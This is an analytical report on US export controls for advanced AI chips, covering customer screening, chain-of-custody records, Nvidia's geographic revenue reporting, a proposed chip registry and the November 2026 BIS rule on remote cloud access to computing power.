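The seller should keep the customer's documents, the screening results, the ownership percentages and its reasons for accepting each explanation, in case BIS asks about the sale years later. Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing* advises keeping records for at least five years.

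### A worked example

Suppose a Portuguese company founded in February 2026 orders 256 servers with eight B200s each, or 2,048 chips. It describes itself as a cloud provider for European start-ups. Shipping to Portugal does not in itself require a licence, so BIS would probably not review the order in advance. Even at the H100's release price, the chips would cost about $70 million. Screening finds no match, but the seller notices five things.

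| What the seller finds | Weight | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| The company is under a year old and has never bought AI chips | Weak alone | Proof of funding, customer contracts, managers with experience |
| Its registered address is a law office | Weak alone | A lease and an installation address |
| It declines installation that the price includes | Moderate | A contract with another qualified installer |
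| A Luxembourg fund owns 60% and will not name its investors | Stops the sale | Evidence of who controls the fund and where they are |
| The data centre has 1 megawatt of power | Stops the sale | A confirmed grid upgrade, or a smaller order |

If each server draws 14 kilowatts at full load, and cooling and other equipment add 30%, the order needs 256 × 14 × 1.3 = 4,659 kilowatts, or about 4.7 megawatts. The site has power for only 54 of the servers, so the seller needs to know where the other 202 would go.

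The company may have an innocent reason, such as ordering early because chips are scarce while it waits for a larger grid connection. The seller could ask the electricity supplier to confirm this, deliver 54 servers now and hold the rest until the power arrives. BIS recommends that suppliers visit the data centre or send an independent auditor to check such claims.

The ownership problem would still stop the sale. If the fund's ultimate parent is in China, the order needs a licence and faces a presumption of denial. The seller cannot rule this out while the fund withholds the names, so it should either refuse the order or take the matter to BIS.

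Cutting the order to 54 servers would remove the mismatch with the power supply, but not all of the risk. Those servers would hold 432 B200s with a combined TPP of about 15.6 million, above the 12 million at which renting to Chinese companies triggers the November rule. BIS's 2025 guidance recommends additional scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more. On the same assumptions, a 10-megawatt site could run about 4,400 B200s, 13 times the number needed to reach the November threshold, so a seller can't assume that a smaller site is safe.

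### Comparing the purpose with the business

In an end-use declaration, a customer states what it intends to do with the chips. The seller can compare this with the customer's corporate records, website and past business. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check as having low effectiveness and enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) checks as having medium effectiveness. These ratings are their judgement, and they did not test either method on real orders.

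Enhanced know-your-customer (KYC) checks rely partly on company filings and ownership data that the buyer does not fully control. They can expose a restricted owner, but Avellar and Grunewald point out that they happen before export and cannot monitor the customer afterwards. An end-use declaration is the buyer's own account, and a prepared buyer can choose a purpose that fits its public profile. This is easy with AI chips because they suit so many kinds of work. A bank, a hospital and a car maker could all have good reasons to buy a few servers. The declaration also does not stop a customer from using the chips for something else after delivery.

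Avellar and Grunewald also propose that accredited auditors review whether sellers have done their KYC properly, and rate this as medium too. Audits would reduce the temptation to file a form without investigating further, but BIS would first have to create an accreditation system.

Checking only what the chips are for can miss a military buyer. In an August 2025 tender, the Air Force Medical University of China's People's Liberation Army sought eight H200s for a platform to support medical AI and biosurveillance research, according to Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Explained* (2025). That purpose fits a medical university, but the buyer's name shows that it belongs to the military.

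### Military and security users in China

In July 2026, C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, published *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, which examined Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted US-designed chips for about $1.7 million, or roughly $30,000 each. The chips were often part of large orders with many products and vendors, and regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sale.

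The findings are better evidence of an open resale market than of military use. C4ADS describes Peking University's ties to the defence industry as indirect. It is concerned about Shanghai Maritime University because the university has supplied a ship design institute ultimately owned by a state defence manufacturer, but the university's purchase had only reached the tender stage. Minzu University, which serves ethnic minorities, bought a facial recognition server for a "smart classroom". This raises an obvious surveillance concern, but C4ADS does not name the chip in the server.

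A contract date also does not show when a chip entered China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, contracted for four A100s. Nvidia could sell that chip to China until the 2022 controls, so these four may have arrived lawfully and been resold later. If so, the original exporter could not have known about a buyer who appeared years afterwards. The reseller, which C4ADS reports was not an authorised Nvidia distributor, could have known who the buyer was.

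Chang Guang, a Chinese satellite company, has reportedly used 16 A800s. The A800 was a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips to stay within the 2022 US export rule. In October 2023 BIS stopped using interconnect speed as a test, which brought the A800 under export controls. If Chang Guang bought the chips before then, their performance alone would not have made the sale unlawful. If it bought them new from abroad afterwards, they were probably diverted. A careful seller in early 2023 could have learned that the buyer ran satellites, but could not have told from that whether the chips were for civilian or military use, because farmers and armies both use satellite images.

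It is easier to tell whether an H200 reached China legally, because Nvidia released the chip after the 2023 rule and the first licensed ones arrived only in 2026. Any H200 there in 2025 had almost certainly been diverted. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on military aircraft and missiles, bought two H200s on 21 October 2026 for 874,700 yuan, or about $123,000, according to Reuters reporting in NDTV Profit's *Chinese Military University Is On US Blacklist Since 2001*. Licensed H200s had started arriving by then, so you can't tell from the model alone whether chips bought that late came from a lawful shipment or from smugglers.

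In either case the university was not an eligible buyer. It has been on the Entity List since 2001, and BIS generally refuses licences to supply it. The buyer of record was its management school, but the listing covers the organisation, whatever a particular department wants the chips for. The Chinese supplier knew its customer's name and could easily have found it on the list. Nvidia did not make the sale and may have had no way of learning about it.

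In January 2026 the university's cybersecurity school also signed two seven-month contracts to use servers with eight H200s each, for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The contracts came months before the first licensed shipments, so the chips had either been diverted or were outside China.

The public records show that restricted organisations obtain small numbers of chips, but they don't show how many chips these organisations have in total or what they run on them. In most of these cases, better questions from the original exporter would have helped only if every later seller had also asked them.

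### Shell companies and the value of a paper trail

Owners can set up a new shell company faster than BIS can list the old one, and screening the new name finds nothing because the company has no history. The Affiliates Rule would help only where a seller can find out who owns the buyer. A suspect buyer can also be a company the chip maker already knows. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that faces allegations of diverting chips to China, was an Nvidia partner.

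BIS has some ways to narrow the gap. One of its red flags is a new customer that shares senior managers with a listed company. In March 2024 BIS also began sending companies letters naming foreign parties that, according to commercial data, have been diverting sensitive goods to Russia. A company can receive a letter even if it has never dealt with those parties, and BIS could send similar letters about AI chips. Both the red flag and the letters still depend on someone having already noticed a suspicious person or firm.

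The usual reply to the objection is that checks do not have to be unbeatable. Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check is useful if it makes evasion harder. A front company needs little more than a registration to pass name screening, but to pass the checks in the May 2025 guidance it also needs believable owners and a site with enough power, and it may have to get through an auditor's visit.

Paperwork should deter small direct purchases more than large ones, because a small order spreads the cost of a convincing front over fewer chips. If a front costs $1 million, it adds about $490 per chip to an order of 2,048, or 1.4% of the H100's release price, which a smuggler could easily absorb. It adds $62,500 per chip to an order of 16, more than Northwestern Polytechnical paid per H200. Small buyers can avoid this cost, though, by going to a reseller that already has stock. For large buyers,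 power and premises are probably better checks than documents, because they are harder to fake and the cost of real ones rises with the size of the order.

Checks also create evidence. Prosecutors can compare a signed false certification with what happened, and an unanswered question in the file can show that the seller knew enough to stop. An honest seller can use the same records to prove what it asked and why it believed the answer. But this evidence usually becomes useful only after the chips are gone and someone has discovered the diversion.

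## Keeping records through distributors, resale and retirement

A seller's customer file records who ordered the chips and what the buyer promised to do with them. An auditor needs records of the hardware itself, made by each company that handled it, to find out whether the chips went where the buyer said. These hardware records form a chain of custody, which is usually good up to the first delivery and patchy after that.

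### Following one server through the paperwork

Every GPU and every server has a serial number. The server maker's build record links the two, which matters because later documents mostly list servers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that an auditor pick chips at random and trace each one from the manufacturer to the data centre. The auditor would first confirm that the sale was authorised by comparing any licence with the purchase order, the invoice, the end-use statement and the electronic export filing. The auditor would then check that the goods moved as declared, using the carrier's tracking data, the waybill that travels with the shipment, and each warehouse's receiving reports.

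Suppose a Californian server maker sells 40 servers, each with eight B200s, to a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. The servers go through a distributor's warehouse in Singapore, and the auditor's sample includes one of them, S-0417.

| Record | Who makes it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Build record | Server maker | S-0417 contains GPUs G-3301 to G-3308 |
| Invoice and export filing | Server maker | 40 servers, end user in Johor |
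| Air waybill to Singapore | Airline | 40 crates, 6,000 kg |
| Warehouse receipt | Distributor | 40 servers, including S-0417 |
| Road waybill to Johor | Trucking company | 40 crates, 4,500 kg |
| Intake log | Data centre | 40 servers, including S-0417 |

The counts and serial numbers agree throughout, but the weights don't. At 150 kg a crate, the load that left Singapore was 1,500 kg too light, which is the weight of ten crated servers holding 80 B200s in total. The trucking company may have mistyped the figure. If it can't explain the difference, someone has to go to Johor and look for S-0417.

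The carrier's record is valuable because the carrier probably has no stake in the sale. If only the distributor's receipt and the data centre's log agree, the evidence is weaker, since two companies working together can make their documents match.

The rarer diversion is, the more servers the auditor should trace. If a fraction f of servers has been diverted, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)^n. For a 95% chance, the auditor needs 59 servers if f is 5%, 299 if it is 1%, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. Sampling servers is better than sampling GPUs, because the eight GPUs in a server normally travel together and checking all of them adds little. The formula assumes that the auditor recognises every diverted server in the sample. If forged papers hide half of them, the sample has to be about twice as large.

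Avellar and Grunewald rate these document checks as low in effectiveness. They expect the checks to work only against people of low to moderate sophistication, because documents can be forged and companies can hide behind obscure corporate structures. They suggest that language models could do much of the reading, on an online platform run by BIS. This would make it practical to check large samples, but it wouldn't help much against a good forgery when nobody else holds a copy of the original. BIS already has the authority to review such documents, but it is unclear how systematically it does so.

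Records can also be incomplete without any forgery. The US export filing covers goods leaving the United States, so a server shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to Malaysia doesn't generate one, even if the EAR apply to it. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the EAR's record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. A data centre can therefore comply with those rules without keeping a list of what is in its racks, unless a licence condition requires one.

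### What each seller has to pass on

In its filings, Nvidia (2026) divides its customers into direct ones, which buy from it, and indirect ones, which buy through another company. The direct customers include server makers, distributors, system integrators, cloud companies and AI developers. Three of them accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of revenue in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia*. Nvidia could therefore learn much about where its hardware goes by getting delivery records from those three companies. Getting records from the many small resellers would take much more work, and a lot of the risk lies with them.

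US law mostly requires sellers to pass warnings down the supply chain. An exporter's invoice for controlled goods must state that the buyer may not resell or transfer them contrary to US law, and a licence holder must tell the other parties in writing about any licence conditions that apply to them. Each later seller must then apply the licensing rules to its own sale.

Sellers have to pass much less information back up the supply chain. If a reseller in Lisbon sells ten servers to a company in Porto and the sale needs no licence, the reseller generally doesn't have to tell BIS, the distributor or Nvidia. The exception is the monthly reports that BIS now requires for some shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries, and these cover only sales to companies with US parents. A chip designer could fill the gap with contracts that require distributors to name every end customer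 and to make their resellers do the same. But it would have to enforce this against companies it doesn't deal with directly.

### Who is liable after a resale

A company that ships without a required licence can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know it needed one. But as Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips on, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them.

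The foreign reseller is liable for its own sales because, as the US government puts it, "the law follows the goods". BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign company without another agency, but putting someone in prison requires the Justice Department to indict and usually extradite them, which takes another government's help. A civil penalty may also be hard to collect from a small firm with no American assets, although BIS can cut such a firm off from US goods.

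These rules give companies at the top of the supply chain little reason to investigate buyers further down. Suppose a server maker could spend $20,000 to investigate the customers of a reseller that has ordered $10 million of servers. If the investigation finds nothing, the company has lost $20,000, and if it finds a front company, the company loses the sale. If the company doesn't investigate and nothing about the order looked suspicious, it keeps the money and probably isn't liable. The ban on self-blinding doesn't require it to investigate.

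Chip designers do have some incentives to get better information about their indirect customers. A government investigation is expensive and embarrassing even for a company that broke no law. Investors also care who the final buyers are. Shareholders have sued Nvidia over statements about how much inventory its sales channels held and how much GPU demand came from cryptocurrency miners, and in March 2026 a court certified a class of investors who bought shares in 2017 and 2018. That case isn't about export controls, and Nvidia may still win it.

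Because liability and access to foreign records are limited, Avellar and Grunewald would use document checks mainly to confirm that US companies and their overseas subsidiaries are not selling directly to prohibited customers. This aim is realistic, but it leaves out later resales, where much of the diversion probably happens.

### What Nvidia's revenue figures show

With no public record of resales, journalists and senators have looked for clues in Nvidia's accounts. Until mid-2025 Nvidia broke down its revenue by the customer's billing address. IBTimes UK's *'Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere'* reports that customers billed in Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion in the year to January 2025, up from $6.8 billion a year earlier. Products shipped to Singapore made up less than 2% of Nvidia's total revenue of $130.5 billion, or less than $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion of products billed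 to Singapore went somewhere else. Singapore's government put deliveries even lower, at under 1% of Nvidia's revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek GPU smuggling probe shows Nvidia's Singapore GPU sales are 28% of its revenue*.

In its report for the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia switched to the location of the customer's headquarters, and Singapore no longer appeared in the table. The company restated earlier years in *Segment Information*, a note in its annual report for the year to January 2026, so readers can compare the two methods for the same twelve months.

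| Year to January 2025 | By billing address | By customer's headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China and Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | Not listed separately |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

Customers headquartered outside the United States, Taiwan and China accounted for only $4.4 billion in total, so at least $19.3 billion of the Singapore billings must have come from companies based in those three places. This supports Nvidia's explanation that foreign companies were using Singapore for invoicing, but it doesn't show where the products went.

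The new method also raised the figure for China by a net $7.9 billion. This increase isn't evidence of smuggling, because Chinese companies could lawfully buy some products at the time, including gaming cards and the H20. The figure may also include chips for servers that Lenovo, which is headquartered in Hong Kong, built for customers elsewhere.

The same caution applies to newer figures. Nvidia had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026. Customers headquartered in the United States accounted for $60.1 billion, those in Taiwan for $27.0 billion, those in China for $7.9 billion and those elsewhere for $1.3 billion. Yet shipments to China of Hopper data centre products, which include the H200, made up less than 1% of data centre revenue, or under $900 million. The remaining revenue from Chinese customers, about $7 billion, came from other products or from shipments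 to other countries, but the table doesn't separate the two.

Taiwan's figure mostly reflects who assembles the servers. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data centre revenue from Taiwanese customers in the year to January 2026 was for end customers in the United States and Europe. So Nvidia has some information about the next buyer, at least for its largest accounts. It did not say where the end customers for the other 24% were.

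Nvidia's critics suspect that it removed Singapore from its accounts to hide something. In June 2025, a month after federal investigators asked it for records, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, its former partner in Singapore. It dropped Singapore from the accounts two quarterly reports later, in November. In a letter of 2 December 2026, published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026), Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren wrote that the change had "effectively obfuscated" sales billed to Singapore. They gave Nvidia until 14 December to reply. The Securities and Exchange Commission is also investigating the company's accounting, according to New York Times reporting cited in Journal du Net's *Deux sénateurs interrogent Nvidia sur un détournement de puces vers la Chine*.

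Huang defended the change at the Senate hearing the next day, testifying that it helped shareholders understand "where our chips were being shipped to", as reported in IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia*. That description of the new table is wrong, because Nvidia warns in the filing that the shipping location may differ from the customer's headquarters. John Reed Stark, a former lawyer at the Securities and Exchange Commission, made the same criticism in EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026). Huang also told senators that Singapore's share had "never been 22 percent". Nvidia's filing for the quarter to July 2025 gave 22% by billing address, so he presumably meant Singapore's share of final demand.

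Neither side has shown why Nvidia made the change. Shivaram Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, thinks public information can't settle the question, according to UA.News' *Nvidia removes Singapore from geographic reporting*. The old table showed outsiders that a lot of money was passing through one small country, though it didn't record deliveries either. Huang agreed to give the Senate Banking Committee a full account of revenue from Southeast Asia and of chips sold or shipped there. If that account lists deliveries by country, it will be more useful than either table, though it will probably cover only the first delivery.

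### Repair, resale and retirement

A chip's export status doesn't change as it ages. Sending an H100 to China after a data centre retires it in 2030 will still need a licence unless BIS changes the rules.

The custody record starts to go out of date long before then, because chips break. If 5% of GPUs fail in a year, the operator of a 20,000-GPU cluster will replace 1,000 of them, and each replacement has a new serial number. If the operator doesn't update its records, an auditor will find hundreds of innocent mismatches, and it would be easy to hide a real loss among them. A manufacturer can limit this by requiring the operator to return the faulty chip before the warranty claim is closed. Warranty claims can also help locate chips, since the owner has to give a serial number and an address for the replacement.

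Someone holding a diverted chip has good reason to have it repaired by an independent workshop instead of the manufacturer. Reuters reported in July 2025 that around a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month. The two repair firms Reuters interviewed worked mainly on H100s and A100s. The A100s may have reached China lawfully before the 2022 export controls, but the controls have covered the H100 almost since its launch, so the H100 repairs are good evidence that diverted chips were in regular use. The repair figures are much weaker evidence of how many diverted chips there were, because they came from the businesses themselves and nobody outside knows the failure rate.

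Resellers in the Chinese contracts that C4ADS studied charged, on average, close to the H100's release price per chip, and Northwestern Polytechnical University paid far more for its H200s. These are small samples, and the contracts don't always show whether a chip was new. But if Chinese buyers will pay close to the original price for older models, smugglers will want the hardware that data centres elsewhere are retiring.

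Bankruptcy can put a large amount of hardware on the market at once. The liquidator has to raise money for creditors and may have no experience of export controls. Each sale is a new transfer under the EAR, with a new buyer to check.

Lenders could help keep track of chips. A lender that accepts servers as collateral needs to know which machines it has a claim on and where they are, so it has a reason to keep a list of serial numbers and send someone to check it. This kind of lending may soon be very large. In August 2026 Nvidia signed preliminary agreements with several large investors to set up financing platforms for AI infrastructure, which are meant to raise more than $500 billion over time. For some projects Nvidia may also bear part of the loss if used equipment sells for less than expected, which would give it a reason to follow the second-hand market. However, a lender's interest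 in the hardware ends when the borrower repays the loan, and if the borrower defaults, the lender may prefer the highest bidder to the safest one.

At the end of a server's life, the operator may reuse it, sell it to a broker or scrap it. To verify that a chip has been decommissioned, an independent person would read the serial number from the hardware, watch the chip being destroyed or returned to the manufacturer, and mark its record closed. Without this check, an owner could report a working chip as scrap and then sell it.

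The main cost of destroying retired chips is their lost resale value, since witnessing the destruction costs little. If retired H100s would fetch $5,000 each, destroying a cluster of 20,000 would cost the owner $100 million. Owners of working chips would accept a rule requiring a checked buyer and an updated record much more readily than compulsory destruction. Destruction makes more sense for faulty chips, which are worth little to the owner but may be worth repairing to someone who can't buy new ones.

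### A central registry

A chip registry would join these scattered records. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed one in 2023 in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, a working paper for the Center for a New American Security, with random inspections to check that owners still had their chips. In a simple version, the manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number, model and first owner. When the chip changed hands, the seller would report the sale and the buyer would confirm it. The entry would close only when someone verified that the chip had been destroyed.

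The main advantage of a chip registry is that it would give sellers a reason to make sure that buyers were real and had registered. When a chip was resold, the seller's name would stay on its entry until the buyer confirmed the transfer. If an inspector later couldn't find the chip, one named company would have to explain why. Under the present rules, investigators have to reconstruct the sequence of owners from the files of several companies, some of which may no longer exist.

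A smuggler wouldn't report the transfer, so the registry entry would still show the old owner and address. The registry would therefore be of limited use without visits or electronic location checks. But it would make those checks much more useful, because an inspector can only notice a missing chip if there is a record that it should be there.

The registry itself would not need a large staff. If 5% of the roughly 20 million AI chips shipped by late 2025 changed hands each year, and an official spent 15 minutes reviewing each transfer, the reviews would take 250,000 hours a year, or about 140 full-time staff. Registering eight-chip servers instead of individual chips would cut that to fewer than 20 people. These rough estimates leave out the time companies would spend reporting, as well as investigations and inspections, which would cost far more than the registry.

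Getting foreign companies to take part would be harder than building the database. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that following chips through foreign owners is practical without formal US agreements with other governments, because doing so requires access to company records and perhaps inspections abroad. Some governments may refuse to let local companies report their customers to the US government. Buyers will also worry about leaks, since a list of who owns which chips would be valuable to competitors, thieves and foreign intelligence services. BIS keeps export filings confidential for similar reasons.

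BIS could start with smaller steps. Avellar and Grunewald suggest extending the record-keeping rules to cover inventories, as BIS did under its abolished Validated End User programme for data centres. BIS could also add serial numbers to the new monthly reports. Neither step would need a new international body, and BIS could enforce both through the companies that want to keep buying American chips. The millions of chips already in use would be harder to record, because their current owners would have to make the first entry themselves, and anyone holding a diverted chip would not register it.

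## Accounting for computing power that is rented out

A registry could correctly show that a server is still in Johor and owned by the Malaysian company that bought it, while a company in Shanghai trains a model on it. The Shanghai company uploads its data and software over the internet and downloads the results, including the weights of any model it has trained.

### Why renting looked lawful

Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS advised in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR. BIS reasoned that the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. A data centre that had acquired its chips lawfully could therefore rent them to a Chinese company that was not allowed to buy them.

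One narrow exception was a May 2025 warning from BIS that Americans who help train AI models may need a licence if they know the work will support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence for an organisation based in a D:5 country. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training.

When the October 2023 rule stopped Chinese companies from buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, renting was the obvious substitute. National Law Review describes developers building data centres in neighbouring countries to supply China with computing power. BIS seems to have thought it needed a new law to stop this. According to WilmerHale, BIS pressed for the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to cloud access. The House of Representatives passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it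 has not become law. As of July 2026, Avellar and Grunewald still described cloud access as not directly regulated under the EAR.

### BIS's reading of the 2023 rule

The 2023 headquarters test, in section 744.23(a)(3) of the EAR, covers advanced chips shipped "for an entity" based in Macau or a D:5 country. In the preamble to the November 2026 rule, BIS maintains that "for" always covered shipments to someone else's data centre if such an entity was its "exclusive or primary" remote user, meaning that it used more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight report that BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

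BIS has a reasonable argument in some cases, such as when a developer builds a data centre around a long contract with a single Chinese tenant and the chips can naturally be described as shipped "for" that tenant. But the 2023 rule did not expressly mention remote use, and companies had two advisory opinions that renting out computing power was outside the EAR. National Law Review mocks the new reading as a retroactive ban that nobody had noticed for three years. A company accused of a past violation would presumably also ask why BIS wanted a new statute if the old rule was enough.

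The old test, as BIS reads it, and the new one can give opposite results. Suppose a small data centre has 100 H100s and a Chinese tenant uses 60 of them. The tenant is the primary user, so the old test applies, but 60 H100s are far below the new threshold. Now suppose a data centre has 100,000 H100s and Chinese tenants use 40,000. They use less than half, so the old test doesn't apply, but they have more than 50 times the computing power that triggers the new control. The choice of test may also affect whether BIS grants a licence, because it reviews applications under the new control case by case and would probably apply a presumption of denial under the old one.

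### How section 744.24 works

Under the new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of the chips involved. The restricted companies are those that the headquarters test covers, wherever their staff log in from.

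The control applies in every foreign country, including to data centres that American companies run. It doesn't apply to data centres in the United States, because chips there have not been exported, as National Law Review points out. An American cloud company could therefore rent 1,000 H100s to a Beijing firm from Virginia without this licence, but would need one to rent them from Frankfurt. This is odd if the aim is to deny Chinese companies computing power, and is probably because BIS regulates exports and had to attach the control to the hardware.

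The same legal constraint probably explains how BIS deals with chips that are already installed. It treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an in-country transfer, even if nobody touches the server. Suppose a Norwegian operator rents 500 H100s (7.9 million TPP) to a Chinese company. If the tenant asks for another 300, which would raise the total to 12.7 million, the operator would need a licence before agreeing. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule applies to whoever possesses the equipment, including an operator that had no part in the original export.

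WilmerHale doubts that Congress has given the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) the authority to impose all of this. The firm also sees signs of disagreement within the government, because BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written by the Treasury and the National Security Council.

An operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a tenant's chips among linked sites. Data centres count as linked if their network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system, and a digital connection is enough. If three linked sites each provide 300 H100s to a Chinese company, their combined total is 14.2 million TPP.

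It is less clear whether an operator must add up the computing power it provides to separate restricted customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s, the operator needs a licence only if the two contracts count together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer find no clear answer in the rule, so a cautious operator would add them up. Operators that run many sites as one pool may also find it hard to establish how much of the pool a given tenant can use. Morrison Foerster suggest considering whether to keep restricted customers' computing separate from everyone else's.

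The rule also covers indirect access. A licence may be necessary if the data centre's customer is an unrestricted company that trains models for a restricted one, takes part in the training, or provides models to it. The last condition, read literally, could cover a French developer that rents 1,000 H100s in Norway and supplies the resulting model to a Chinese car maker. The data centre's operator would have to know what its customer sells and to whom, which an ordinary hosting contract may not require the customer to disclose.

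### What the threshold allows

This control's limit of 12,000,000 TPP lets a data centre provide up to 757 H100s, at 15,832 TPP each, to restricted companies without a licence. National Law Review calculates that 334 B200s would exceed the limit, as would five racks of 72. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP each year without a licence, more than twice this limit.

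To see what 757 H100s could do, multiply their speed by the time they run. AI researchers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP):

FLOP = peak rate × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak rate that the chips achieve in practice, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run training job. An H100's peak rate is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds. In that time, 757 chips would perform 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 × 757, or about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

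DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in December 2024 that it trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, and that the model uses 37 billion weights to process each token. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so V3 required 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24, operations (FLOP). Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the largest Llama 3.1 model, which it released the same year.

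| Training run | FLOP | Time on 757 H100s at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 4 months |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | About 4 years |
| A hypothetical larger run | 10^26 | More than 10 years |

DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million GPU-hours, which would take 757 chips about five months, so the first estimate is slightly optimistic.

The threshold is low enough to stop a restricted company from training a frontier model in one foreign data centre without a licence. It still allows the company to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3, which was among the best open models when it came out but is now two years old. It also leaves plenty of computing power for adapting or running existing models, and for the smaller military projects that worry BIS.

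The threshold limits how much computing power a company can have at one time, but not how long it can use it. A tenant with 757 H100s for a year could perform about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP without triggering the control. A tenant with 3,000 H100s for a week would trigger it despite performing only about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. BIS may have preferred this kind of limit because a seller or operator can check it before signing a contract, without predicting how heavily the tenant will use the chips.

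It also treats some chips more strictly than others. Restricted companies could use up to 333 B200s in a data centre without a licence but only 222 B300s, because the B300's faster 4-bit arithmetic raises its TPP. For 16-bit training, 222 B300s have about a third less total computing power than 333 B200s.

### Tenants who were already there

Data centres that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies before 19 November 2026 have 90 days to obtain a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer calcul“the deadline” as 17 February 2027. The licence must be granted by then, so an operator that applied in early December would need BIS to assess its tenants and approve the application in about ten weeks.

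The rule doesn't define "significant" for this purpose, though A&O Shearman think it reasonable to expect the 12 million TPP threshold to apply.

It is also unclear what law an operator would break by missing the deadline. The main control applies to transactions, and there may be no new transaction if the same tenant keeps using the same servers. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify the prohibition that these licences would lift. The stated consequence is "future export restrictions", which probably means that BIS would cut the data centre off from new American chips. That would matter a great deal to a growing cloud company, but much less to an operator with one large cluster, one Chinese tenant and no plans to expand.

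### The exemption for recommender systems

Section 744.24 does not require a licence if restricted companies use the computing power only for commercial recommender systems. The system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and it may not generate text, images, audio, video or software. The supplier must also report the arrangement to the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau allows the exemption because it reasons that recommender systems don't pose the same threat to national security.

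The exemption spares a common commercial use but is difficult to enforce, because the same GPUs can switch from running a recommender system to training a language model within hours. An operator that rents out whole servers often can't see which software a tenant is running, and many customers would refuse to let it look. BIS will receive a description of the intended use, but would need evidence from inside the data centre to know whether the tenant kept to it.

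A large internet company may also want to use one cluster for several purposes. If it runs even a small generative AI project on chips that the supplier reported as recommender hardware, the chips are no longer used exclusively for recommendations, so the exemption no longer applies.

### Records of the data centre's own checks

Sellers must be able to give BIS the information they obtain about a data centre's own KYC checks. The records must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls any of the customers. National Law Review explains that BIS included control to stop companies avoiding the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. A customer with a Singaporean parent and a 40% Chinese shareholder might pass a simple headquarters test, but the data centre would still have to ask whether that shareholder controlled the customer.

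The notice that a seller sends with a licence-free shipment must also make clear who has to obtain a licence if the use later changes. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the company that uses or transfers the hardware for the restricted purpose must obtain it. An operator that has received the notice will find it hard to argue that it didn't know about the rule.

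These records describe the customers on the day of the sale. Unless the data centre buys more hardware, the seller may have no reason to ask again, and the operator has to notice for itself when it approaches the threshold.

### Provisioning audits

A compute provisioning audit checks how much computing power a cloud company has supplied to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald propose that each cloud company compile its billing records, usage records and allocation logs, which record the chips assigned to each customer and for how long. The company would use the FLOP formula to calculate each customer's total and report the totals to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year. If it had no record of utilisation, it could assume a standard figure or estimate one from electricity use.

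The audit is useful mainly because the records should agree. For example, a provider with 4,000 H100s has 8.64 million GPU-hours available in 90 days. Suppose its allocation logs show 7.8 million hours in use, but its bills cover only 6 million. The 1.8 million unbilled hours are equivalent to 833 H100s running for all 90 days, enough to exceed the threshold. The provider may have used them for its own research, given them away in free trials, or supplied them to a customer that it left off the list.

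Avellar and Grunewald designed these audits before the November rule, with possible limits on total FLOP in mind. An auditor checking section 744.24 would need to use the same logs to find the most computing power that restricted customers could use at any one time. Half-yearly totals could hide this figure, because a customer that used 3,000 H100s for a week would appear to have used very little over six months.

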